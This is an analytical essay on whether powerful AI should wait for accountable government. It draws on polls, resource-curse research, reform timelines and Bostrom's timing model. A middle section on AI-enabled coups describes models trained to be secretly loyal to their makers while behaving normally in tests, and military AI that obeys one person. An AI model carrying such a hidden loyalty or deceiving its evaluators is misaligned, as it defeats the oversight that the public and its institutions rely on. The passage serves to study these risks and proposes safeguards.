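Bashir (2015) criticised Gilens and Page's statistics, finding in simulations that their kind of test tended to underestimate the influence of people in the middle. Bashir also found that average Americans had got their way about as often as the rich when the two disagreed. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the remaining 185, the rich won 53% of the time and the middle 47%.

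These figures make it hard to argue that the rich simply run the country. They do not show that the middle has much power either, because a government that decided those 185 questions by coin toss would have produced almost the same split. When the two groups agree, the outcome cannot show which of them the government followed. It may have followed neither, like the dictator in Manin and colleagues' example who happens to want what the people want.

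The agreement between the rich and people with middle incomes may not last. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, argue that if AI lowers the value of human labour and its profits go to a few, inequality will grow and give the wealthy more influence over government, making government less able to reduce inequality. If that happens, the two groups would have much more to disagree about than they did between 1981 and 2002, and people with middle incomes would less often get the policies they want just because the rich want them too.

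### What people think of their governments

Surveys of trust cover more countries. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports on a survey of 33 members of the OECD, a policy forum made up mostly of rich democracies, and five countries that want to join. The United States was not included. In the member countries surveyed, an average of 40% of people have high or moderately high trust in their national government, and 43% have low or no trust. Some 68% believe that voting influences what the government does, but only 31% believe that people like them have a say in its decisions. Trust in the government is 47 percentage points higher among people who feel they have a say than among those who don't.

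Trust in the Greek government fell from 32% in 2023 to 24% in 2025, ot.gr (2026) reports, even though the average across all the countries surveyed rose slightly, from 39% to 40%. Greece has the same V-Dem score as the United States.

Low trust does not prove poor accountability, however. A free press gives citizens reasons to distrust their government, while people who live under censorship may trust theirs because they never hear what it does wrong. Trust also depends on who is in power. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) finds that partisanship and the feeling of having a say are the two factors most closely tied to trust.

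Partisanship can strongly affect how Americans judge their democracy. Between April 2024 and March 2026, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the share of Republicans who called American democracy a good example for other countries rose from 17% to 38%, according to Pew Research Center. Among Democrats it fell from 22% to 12%. But dislike of the other party's president cannot explain why 51% of Republicans were dissatisfied with how their democracy was working, as were 69% of Americans overall.

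### The public and the pace of AI

AI itself offers a direct test. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of respondents thought that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop:

| Pollster and dates | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence" in the US is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% too quickly |
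| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What US AI companies should do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development" | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | Whether US AI companies should stop or slow down developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Whether AI technology in the US is "developing too fast", "not developing fast enough" or about right | 64% too fast |
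| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly |

In September, President Trump rejected an AI slowdown. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", though he said the country could have some guardrails. Many of his voters seem to disagree. In three of the four polls with results by party, 54% to 59% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. In the CBS poll, 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop.

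On its own, this is weak evidence that the government ignores the public. Poll results depend heavily on wording. The CBS and Quinnipiac polls took place about a week apart, but their totals differ by 22 points, and the share who wanted a complete stop was 12% in one and 30% in the other. Quinnipiac's question included a reason to slow down and a point at which the delay would end, while the CBS question included neither. None of the five questions mentioned China, which was Trump's reason for refusing, or any other possible downside of a slowdown. No pollster asked whether AI should wait for more accountable government.

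Any government will also disagree with the majority on some issues, so Gilens and Page needed many questions. They gave governments four years to act, but four of these polls were only weeks old when Americans voted in November. Accountable officials may defy the polls as long as they explain the decision and voters can respond. Trump gave a reason in public, and voters then took Congress away from his party, though they were voting on many other things too.

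The polls also cannot show whom the government listened to instead. Dario Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, was among the industry leaders who had called for a slower pace, and the administration turned him down along with the public. The gap between public opinion and policy would be much better evidence if it lasted for years under presidents of both parties, and if policy moved when donors changed their minds but not when voters did.

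### Money from the AI industry

The industry spends heavily on politics. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that opposes strict AI rules, was launching with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Technology and energy companies also lobbied Congress heavily over the data centre permitting bill, as Symons complained.

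Donations and lobbying show how much AI companies want to influence policy, but they don't show how far the companies succeed. Donors often support politicians who already agree with them, and AI companies are funding both sides of the argument. Proving capture would require evidence that the money changed officials' decisions.

The state of the regulators is better evidence of whether governments answer to the public. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) notes that the federal government's AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion on overseeing drugs. The centre's tests are secret, and companies can choose whether to take part. The Supreme Court has also let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. Kornbluh is arguing for tougher rules, but a small agency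 that cannot compel AI companies to cooperate would struggle to supervise them even if they made no political donations.

Kornbluh also describes signs that Congress is listening to the public. Members of both parties want the largest developers to keep a working off switch for their most powerful models, and a separate bill would have government-assigned testers check models before release. These bills are only proposals, and passing them would be much stronger evidence that Congress is listening.

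### Where the first premise holds

The premise that governments do not reliably serve the public is true of China, whose people cannot vote out their rulers and have very little freedom to challenge them. It is probably also true of the United States. The best evidence is that checks on the president have weakened, which several sets of ratings reflect. The claim that American policy follows only the rich is much less well supported, and the 2026 midterms show that voters can still remove politicians from office.

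The premise that governments don't answer to the public is hard to defend in Denmark. France, Germany and Spain are much closer to Denmark than to the United States on checks and the rule of law, while Poland and Italy are in between. The finding that only 31% of people feel they have a say suggests that even well-rated governments could listen better, but that is a milder criticism than saying they are unaccountable. A readiness test would also have to set how high a score is good enough.

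The first premise, that governments do not now answer to the public, is strongest for the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. This helps the institutions-first side, but it also suggests a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. If Denmark's government is accountable enough, the premise gives Denmark no reason to wait, and the argument becomes about who should build powerful AI rather than whether anyone should.

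A good score may not last, either. In 2015 the United States and Germany both scored 0.85, so a test based on this score would have treated them the same. By 2025 the United States had fallen to 0.57.

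## Judging whether powerful AI would make bad government permanent

Americans can still reverse that decline by voting out the people responsible for it. The main argument for waiting is that powerful AI could take this ability away. A bad government with such AI might never have to give up power, and it would then be too late for the reforms that were supposed to come first.

### Why rulers have always needed other people

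*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which people keep a state working in their interest. One is deliberate, such as voting. The other is a side effect of the state's reliance on people to do its work, pay its taxes and fight its wars. That reliance is easy to overlook because every known state has depended on it.

Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance made states more inclusive. A ruler who needed motivated soldiers and educated workers had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Dictators need less consent, but even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside during a coup.

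Replacing soldiers with obedient machines would remove a check that soldiers can provide by holding back. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, and lawmakers got into the building and voted the decree down within hours.

Weapons have previously changed how many people a ruler needs. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe how bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became more evenly spread.

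AI could reduce the number of people a ruler needs even further than bronze did, because it could replace clerks and taxpaying workers as well as soldiers. Rulers would still grow old, fall out with their allies and lose wars, but a government can be entrenched even if it doesn't last forever. This could happen through a coup, ordinary people losing bargaining power, or gradual changes that nobody planned.

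### Coups that need very few people

A coup normally needs many accomplices, any of whom can refuse to take part or inform on the others. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

The easiest scenario to picture starts inside the government. An army replaces soldiers with machines because machines are cheaper and fewer soldiers die. The machines obey the chain of command, which has the head of state at the top. If the head of state then orders them to close the legislature, nobody is left in the chain to refuse. Every step before that order could be legal and even popular.

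A coup could also start inside an AI company. Its leaders might train a model that is secretly loyal to them but behaves normally in tests, and the government might then buy that model for its armed forces. If the company also used the model to build later models, those could have the same secret loyalty.

Or the plotters might have better AI than everyone else. A few people in a company or a ministry could have exclusive access to systems that far outperform humans at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. They could use those systems to gain power bit by bit until nobody could stop them.

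Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for each route. They want developers to enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several parties so that no small group has sole access. They want governments to set principles for official use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

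Accountable institutions would help most against a leader who openly replaces soldiers with AI. A legislature can refuse to fund an army that answers to one person, and it can require military AI to disobey illegal orders. The law would also have to specify whether the AI should obey the president or the court when the president calls an order legal and a court disagrees. Human officers now have to make that choice themselves.

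If nobody can find a secret loyalty hidden in a model, however, an honest parliament will buy the model as readily as a corrupt one. Preventing this takes better tests, which a government could fund without reforming itself. Exclusive access would be easier to prevent if inspectors had the right to see what companies have built in-house, a right the American testing centre lacks.

Elected leaders have also overturned democratic government. Alberto Fujimori won a free election in Peru in 1990, and two years later he closed Congress and purged the courts with the army's support. A country could pass a test of accountability, acquire powerful AI, and then elect a leader like Fujimori, but with an army that could not refuse orders.

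This is a reason to care less about a country's score on a particular date and more about protections that still work after a bad leader takes office. A legislature could adopt many of these protections in one law without becoming more responsive to the public in general. The threat of a coup is therefore a strong reason to keep AI out of the chain of command until the protections exist, but a weaker reason to make all AI development wait for general reform. Supporters of waiting can answer that leaders who already escape scrutiny are unlikely to limit their own power, so some reform has to come first.

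### Governments that no longer need taxpayers

A government could also stop serving people without a coup, because it no longer gains much from them. According to Drago and Laine, powerful institutions invest in ordinary people because they bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, and because they can threaten those in power, by voting or by revolt. If AI did most of the work, the money would come from the companies that own the AI, and a state that paid for schools would get little back.

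Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries with valuable natural resources to be worse governed. They suggest that one warning sign would be other rich countries' governments starting to rely on AI companies for revenue the way Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil. Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%, while corporate taxes of all kinds made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022.

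Even if AI made a society rich enough to look after everyone, people would depend on the generosity of those who no longer needed them. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would reduce the harm, but they point out that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point.

Another reply is that people can have political power without economic power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. This suggests that elections can give people some of the power that Drago and Laine attribute to labour. But pensioners live among workers, taxpayers and soldiers who would object if the government cancelled an election. Nobody knows whether elections would survive if almost everyone did as little paid work as pensioners do.

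### The evidence from oil

Oil states come closest to a test, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing their people much. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviewed the research and found strong evidence that oil helps dictatorships last. Between 1960 and 2008, no dictatorship with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. A statistical summary of 29 studies also found that oil harmed democracy.

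The usual explanation is that a government with oil money can lower taxes and spend more on its supporters, so people have less reason to demand a say. Ross describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia that fits this explanation. A treatment based on taxation led villagers to monitor their officials more closely, while one based on a windfall did not. But he calls the cross-country evidence for this explanation somewhat fragile, perhaps because governments hide or misreport so much of their oil income.

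*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) challenged the idea of the resource curse. Oil states may differ from other states in ways that oil did not cause. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over a long period and checked whether it became more authoritarian as it came to rely more on resources. They found that it did not, and many of their results suggested that resources had helped democracy.

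Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, which went back to 1800, and concluded that each side was partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate of those with an oil income of at least $500 a person. Haber and Menaldo had also argued against a resource curse on the grounds that most resource-rich states became more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross replied that states without oil had made much more progress over the same period.

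Andersen and Ross think the difference appeared because oil profits shifted from companies to governments. A few large international companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments in the developing world nationalised their oil industries. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since oil prices also rose sharply in the 1970s.

If they are right, it matters a great deal who receives the profits from AI. Those profits now go mainly to private companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. The danger would grow if a government took most of the money. Ross cites a study of five former Soviet oil producers, which found that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. That risk is awkward for Lazar and Pascal, who want a public AI developer, and for anyone who hopes the state will tax AI companies heavily and share out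 the proceeds.

The oil evidence is also much stronger for dictatorships than for democracies. Ross found that oil makes democracies more stable in some studies but has no such effect in others. A smaller group of studies suggests that oil stabilises rich democracies with strong institutions but helps to break down accountability in poorer or weaker ones. Similarly, in a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti that Drago and Laine cite, most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

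This is probably the best empirical argument for putting institutions first. Norway had been a stable democracy with little corruption for decades before it found oil, and its national oil fund was worth over $300,000 per Norwegian when Drago and Laine wrote. But strong institutions are not complete protection. Ross describes seven studies of local politics in countries including Brazil, India and the United States, all of which found that windfalls helped elected officials stay in office longer. In Brazil, windfalls also led to less educated candidates for mayor.

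AI could be worse than oil, because an oil state still needs people to guard and run it. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource incomes per person, and each spent decades under a single autocrat. Yet Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea cut them only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research that attributes the generosity of Oman and most Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. A ruler with an automated police force would have much less to fear from a revolt.

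Accountable institutions could stop a government from quietly keeping AI revenue for itself by putting the money into a fund with public accounts or giving each citizen a legal right to a share. But they couldn't restore the bargaining power people get from doing work the state needs, so a later government could cancel the payments at less risk. Drago and Laine therefore want more democratic institutions together with technology that keeps people economically useful and distributes AI widely. They don't think slowing technology down would be enough.

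### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of the state even if nobody tried to take it from them. For example, a ministry might use AI to draft its rules because AI is faster. The rules would become more complicated, since AI can cope with that. Officials would soon need AI to tell them what the law is, and auditors would need AI to check the officials. Ministers would still sign every decision but could no longer judge whether it was good. A country that insisted on human officials would fall behind those that used AI.

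In the milder version of this future, people grow richer and have better public services and less crime, but their votes affect less and less of what the state does. In the extreme version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and the state treats human involvement as a security risk. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not prevent either version, because every system could follow its instructions while the state as a whole drifted away from what people want.

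Attempts to repair one part of society can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and uses the money to support everyone who has lost a job. People would be better off, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. They would therefore lose leverage over the government, which would gain power over them.

Accountable institutions could slow the drift by requiring that humans make certain decisions and by insisting on laws people can understand. They could also track how much AI actually decides. But Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more valuable the benefits a limit gives up, the harder companies and governments will try to get around it. Voters may also prefer services run by AI, and a responsive government would then have to provide them, which could even speed up the drift.

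This is a serious problem for the institutions-first claim. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. If accountable government would not stop it, waiting for accountable government would mostly postpone disempowerment. Waiting would be more useful if researchers used the time to look for a remedy, but then the wait should end when they find one rather than when government becomes accountable.

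The forecast is open to doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. People who are losing power may well interrupt that progress. In 2026, American voters backed restrictions on data centres almost everywhere the question was on the ballot. Unlike a coup, a slow process gives people time to notice and object. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, so people might object less even as they had more reason to.

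### Companies, competitors and the lack of a precedent

Private companies may be a greater danger than governments because they build the most capable systems and can use them first. Making ministers more accountable would do nothing about a chief executive with a secretly loyal model unless ministers also gained the power to inspect and overrule the company. Bullock, Hammond and Krier's warning about a state too weak to restrain private actors applies here.

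A halt would restrain companies too, but only while it lasted. If the condition for lifting it applied only to governments, companies would be no more accountable when it ended than when it began. Giving the state more power over companies is also risky, because a government that can seize a company's models to prevent a coup by the company can also use them to stage its own.

Competition between AI systems might protect the public from both. If the army, the courts, the opposition and the press each used AI from a different developer, one disloyal system could not control them all, and the others might expose it. Drago and Laine expect several AI powers of comparable strength, partly because they think slow progress in robotics will hold back whoever is ahead. But this protection works only if the competitors remain similar in strength and some are backed by armed force, since a newspaper's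 AI could expose a coup but be unable to stop a drone army.

Competition also drives the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because companies and governments hand decisions to AI for fear that their rivals will do it first. A world with many competing AI systems could therefore be safer from coups but more exposed to this gradual disempowerment.

The weakest point of the argument for waiting is that nobody has seen AI entrench a government. Oil states came to depend less on their taxpayers, but no state has ever stopped needing taxpayers, soldiers and officials all at once. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a future in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but he calls it a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. He also thinks AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

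The lack of a precedent is only weak evidence that entrenchment won't happen, because no earlier technology could have replaced all these people. But without a precedent, any figure for the risk is a guess, even one based on the oil studies or the history of coups.

### Which harms a later government could repair

Supporters of waiting can argue that the exact odds matter less when one of the possible mistakes is permanent. A country can stop waiting if the danger turns out to be exaggerated, but if it goes ahead and loses the ability to govern itself, it cannot get that ability back.

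A simple calculation shows what this reversibility argument needs. Let *p* be the chance of entrenchment if developers go ahead now, and *q* the chance if they wait for reform. Let *L* be the harm that entrenchment would do and *C* the harm that the delay would do, in the same units. Waiting is better if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*

The benefit of waiting depends on how far reform would lower *p*, not just on how high *p* is. If reform cut *p* from 10% to 4%, waiting would be worthwhile as long as entrenchment was more than about 17 times as bad as the delay. If reform cut it only to 9%, entrenchment would have to be more than 100 times as bad. Accountable institutions could probably make it much less likely that a president openly builds a personal army of machines. They would do much less to prevent secret loyalties, and perhaps nothing to prevent gradual disempowerment.

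Anyone who treats *L* as infinite could also use the argument to justify a wait of any length for the tiniest reduction in risk. Waiting can itself do permanent harm, because people may die before a cure arrives.

*L* is very large only if people cannot correct the harm later. To correct it, they have to be able to discover what went wrong and force those in power to change it. Many of the harms that people fear from AI start out correctable and become permanent only if something else happens first:

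| Harm | How people could correct it | What would make it permanent |
|---|---|---|
| AI puts many people out of work | Taxes, benefits and help with finding new work | The unemployed lose their political influence before the government acts |
| AI wrongly denies people benefits | Appeals, compensation and better software | No official can do the work or check it without AI |
| AI profits go to a few owners | Higher taxes, or breaking up the companies | The owners gain control of the legislature |
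| The government spies on its opponents | Court rulings, new laws or a change of government | The spying stops opponents from organising or winning elections |
| Military AI has a secret loyalty | Replacing the system | The plotters act before anyone discovers it |
| The armed forces obey only one person | Changing who commands them | That person uses them to stay in power |

The first three harms could ruin many lives, but a government that still answers to voters can do something about them, so they are a reason for repair rather than waiting. The same is true of spying while courts and elections still work. The case for waiting depends on the events in the right-hand column and on how much warning people would get.

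A coup might come without warning, so safeguards against one cannot be left until later. But the worst coup risks come from particular uses of AI, such as automated soldiers and police, and from exclusive access to the best systems. A government could ban or restrict both while companies kept developing AI for medicine. This is a serious alternative to delaying all powerful AI, though somebody would have to enforce the restrictions against the government itself.

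Narrow bans would do little to protect people's bargaining power, because people would lose it as AI succeeded at ordinary jobs. A general wait would at least delay that loss. Whether a country needs to act in advance depends on how fast the loss would happen. It could track this through the share of its revenue that comes from AI companies and the share of official work that people can still do without AI. Voters would have many elections in which to respond if these figures changed over several decades, but they might get only one chance, or none, if the change happened within a single term of office.

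## Comparing the time reform takes with the cost of delay

Waiting for accountable government would delay powerful AI for as long as the reforms take. The calculation that weighed entrenchment against delay used *C* for the harm done by the delay, without estimating it. That harm depends mostly on how many years reform takes and what people could have gained from AI in the meantime.

### How long the fastest reformers took

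*Lessons from National and International Responses*, part of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2011*, gives estimates by the researchers Lant Pritchett and Frauke de Weijer of how many years fragile states would take to reach "good enough governance". Fragile states are countries with weak institutions and often a recent history of violence. The estimates start from these countries' average quality of government and assume that they improve as fast as the fastest reformers of the twentieth century.

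| Measure | Average pace of the 20 fastest countries | Pace of the single fastest country |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the military out of politics | 17 years | 10 years |
| Quality of the bureaucracy | 20 years | 12 years |
| Corruption (first index) | 27 years | 14 years |
| Corruption (second index) | 27 years | 16 years |
| Government effectiveness | 36 years | 13 years |
| Rule of law | 41 years | 17 years |

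A country could reach the "good enough" threshold and still have plenty of bribery and slow courts. Even so, the World Bank concludes that the fastest transformations took a generation. It thinks no country today is likely to manage one in three to five years, the usual planning period for national leaders and foreign donors.

The underlying data run only from 1985 to 2009, so the longest figures, such as 41 years to improve the rule of law, must be projections. The averages also come from the 20 best performers, so an ordinary reformer would take longer. None of the measures covers whether voters can remove a government or whether policy follows what they want, two of the four parts of accountability on which the institutions-first claim depends.

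### Why a rich democracy might be faster or slower

The United States and Germany passed this threshold long ago, so the table cannot show how long they would need. In the United States, the problem is weakened checks on the president, and restoring checks that worked until recently may be quicker than building them for the first time. The World Bank notes that most of Europe and Japan transformed their institutions quickly and smoothly after the mid-twentieth-century wars because they already had a long history of national institutions and an educated population. Portugal and South Korea, two of the fastest reformers in the data, had similar advantages.

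Some obstacles are bigger in an old democracy, however. For example, Congress cannot overturn the Supreme Court's ruling on dismissing agency heads by passing an ordinary law. The Court would have to reverse itself, or three-quarters of the states would have to ratify a constitutional amendment. The standard is also higher, because a government that can keep soldiers out of politics may still be too weak to supervise a company with powerful AI.

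Hurrying can make reform fail. The World Bank describes "premature load-bearing", which means demanding too much of a new institution before it is strong enough. Chad set up a body to hold its government to account for how it spent money from newly discovered oil. The body depended on local civil society groups, which could not stand up to the government under pressure, and the arrangement collapsed. A country that created an AI regulator in a year to end a wait on powerful AI could repeat this mistake.

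The Center for Global Development's *Results Not Receipts* argues that the literature is too pessimistic about the speed of reform and that institutions can change faster than the usual indicators suggest. If that is right, a country might reform in time but keep delaying powerful AI because its scores did not yet reflect the change.

The length of the wait depends on what has to be reformed. It might take four years, or one presidential term, to pass a few specific laws, such as a right for inspectors to see what AI companies have built and a ban on armies that answer to one person. Reforming courts, regulators and the civil service so that people can rely on them might take twenty. Both figures are assumptions for testing how much the length of the wait matters.

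### How fast AI is moving

AI is on a much shorter schedule than either. Amodei forecast powerful AI within another year or two, assuming the existing trend would continue, and there is now evidence that the trend has steepened.

That evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. The assessment took 11 weeks, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR studied internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

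The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so messier work may be speeding up less. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so legislators who wanted to know how much time they had would have to rely on METR's summary.

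A doubling in the speed of AI research is already a problem for slow institutions, and the speed may keep rising. Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) points out that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, an extrapolation she calls naive leads to superintelligence within a year (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Mowshowitz accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

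Google DeepMind's experience seemed different. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes the lab's October 2026 report, which found no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements do not strictly conflict, since AI could contribute a lot to progress that would otherwise have slowed down. Still, the interview makes the October report weaker evidence that there is plenty of time for reform.

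Waiting for reform delays powerful AI only if the reform finishes after the AI would otherwise have arrived, so faster AI progress means a longer wait for the same reform. If powerful AI is six years away, a country could complete a four-year reform without delaying it. If it is one year away, the same reform would require a three-year wait, and a twenty-year reform would require a nineteen-year wait.

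### Bostrom's surgery analogy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make extinction from AI a serious subject of study. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long superintelligence can be delayed before the delay does more harm than good. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who might die immediately in an operation but will die of the disease without one. The patient might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, though not for too long. Bostrom thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, while people who refuse to build superintelligence will still die of disease and old age, at a rate of about 170,000 a day.

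The simplest version of the model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today can expect to live about 40 more years, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and someone who faced that risk forever would live about 1,400 years on average.

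If *P* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, going ahead increases life expectancy when

(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *P* is below about 97%. The threshold is surprisingly high because the possible gain is so large: even a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average. The result also assumes that the choice is between now and never.

Bostrom finds that if people can choose the date, waiting often makes sense, but usually not for long. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show the best delay for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. With a starting risk of 20%, it is best to go ahead at once if the risk falls by 1% of its current level each year, to wait about eight months if it falls by 10%, and to wait 2.6 years if it falls by 50%. If the risk falls even faster, the best delay is shorter because the safety work is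 finished sooner. Long waits make sense mainly when the starting risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate rate.

Bostrom prefers to build the AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely, because researchers learn most from testing the real system. This reasoning applies poorly to political reform, since a legislature can strengthen the courts before superintelligence exists. Pausing after the AI is built would also leave a few people with exclusive access to the most powerful system in the world, which is one way a coup could start.

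### When another year of waiting is worthwhile

Bostrom's *P* is the risk of extinction. To apply the model to the institutions-first claim, we can redefine *P* as the chance that powerful AI leads to a bad government that nobody can remove. For now, we assume this would be as bad as everyone dying.

In the model, *m*₀ is the share of people who die each year without powerful AI (1/40, or 2.5%), and *m*₁ is the share who would die each year if all went well (1/1,400).

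When *P* is 20%, waiting one more year has to lower the risk by about 1.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. During that year 2.5% of people die, and each of them loses an 80% chance of living another 1,400 years, which is worth 1,120 years. Averaged over the whole population, the loss is 2.5% of 1,120, or 28 years per person. Waiting also guarantees people a year of ordinary life, so the reduction in risk has to be worth at least 27 years per person, and each percentage point removed is worth 14 years.

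In general, another year is worthwhile when

yearly fall in *P* > *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

With these numbers the right-hand side is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 0.019. One can also derive the rule from the formula in Bostrom's appendix by finding when a slightly later launch increases the expected number of years. The required fall gets a little larger as the risk declines, because people who die while waiting then lose a better chance of a long life.

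If the twenty-year reform cut the risk from 20% to 5%, the risk would fall by only 0.75 percentage points a year. Going ahead now would give each person 1,120 expected years, while waiting would give 822, because about 39% of the people alive today would die before the reform was complete. The four-year reform may do less good in the end, but if it cut the risk to 10%, the risk would fall by 2.5 points a year. Waiting for it would give each person 1,144 expected years, slightly more than going ahead.

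The margin is small, because if the same four-year reform took five years, waiting would be slightly worse than going ahead. With a starting risk of 20%, even a reform that removed all the danger would be worth waiting for only if it took less than about nine years. The quickest change in Pritchett and de Weijer's estimates was getting the military out of politics, which took ten years at the pace of the fastest country ever.

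The twenty-year reform becomes worthwhile if today's risk of entrenchment is above about 41%, assuming that reform would still reduce it to 5%. The whole dispute could therefore depend on whether today's risk is nearer 20% or 50%, and any such figure is a guess. Safety researchers could also use the wait to reduce the technical risks, which would add to its benefit.

The rule also works only if risk falls during the wait, which time alone does not guarantee. American institutions got worse between 2015 and 2025 by V-Dem's measure. Waiting through a decade like that would have led to many deaths and made the eventual launch more dangerous.

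### If the bad outcome is not death

Treating entrenchment as death may exaggerate the case for waiting, because entrenchment would not kill everyone. Suppose people under a permanently bad government would still get the new medicine and live for 1,400 years, but each year would be worth only half as much to them as a good year. The bad outcome would then be worth 700 good years instead of none.

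Going ahead now would give people the equivalent of 1,260 good years on average. Waiting four years would give 1,207 and waiting twenty would give 844, so even the four-year reform would no longer be worthwhile. Removing a point of risk would be worth only 7 years, while people who die waiting would lose even more than before. For waiting to be worthwhile, the risk would have to fall by about 4.4 points a year, more than twice the rate needed when the bad outcome was death.

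The result changes again if the rulers keep the medicine for themselves. Everyone else might then live another 40 years at half the value, equivalent to 20 good years. Compared with a possible 1,400, that is almost the same as dying now, so the quick reform is worthwhile. A ruler who no longer needed workers or soldiers would have little reason to keep everyone else alive for centuries, so this version deserves at least as much weight as the first.

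The table gives the results of these calculations in expected years of good life per person. It also includes a case in which people value each year 3% less than the one before, and one in which AI adds only 20 years to people's lives.

| Assumption | Go ahead now, at 20% risk | Wait 4 years, then 10% risk | Wait 20 years, then 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bad outcome is death | 1,120 | 1,144 | 822 |
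| Long lives worth half as much | 1,260 | 1,207 | 844 |
| 40-year lives worth half as much | 1,124 | 1,146 | 823 |
| Death, with future years discounted by 3% a year | 26 | 27 | 22 |
| Death, and AI adds only 20 years to life | 48 | 53 | 50 |

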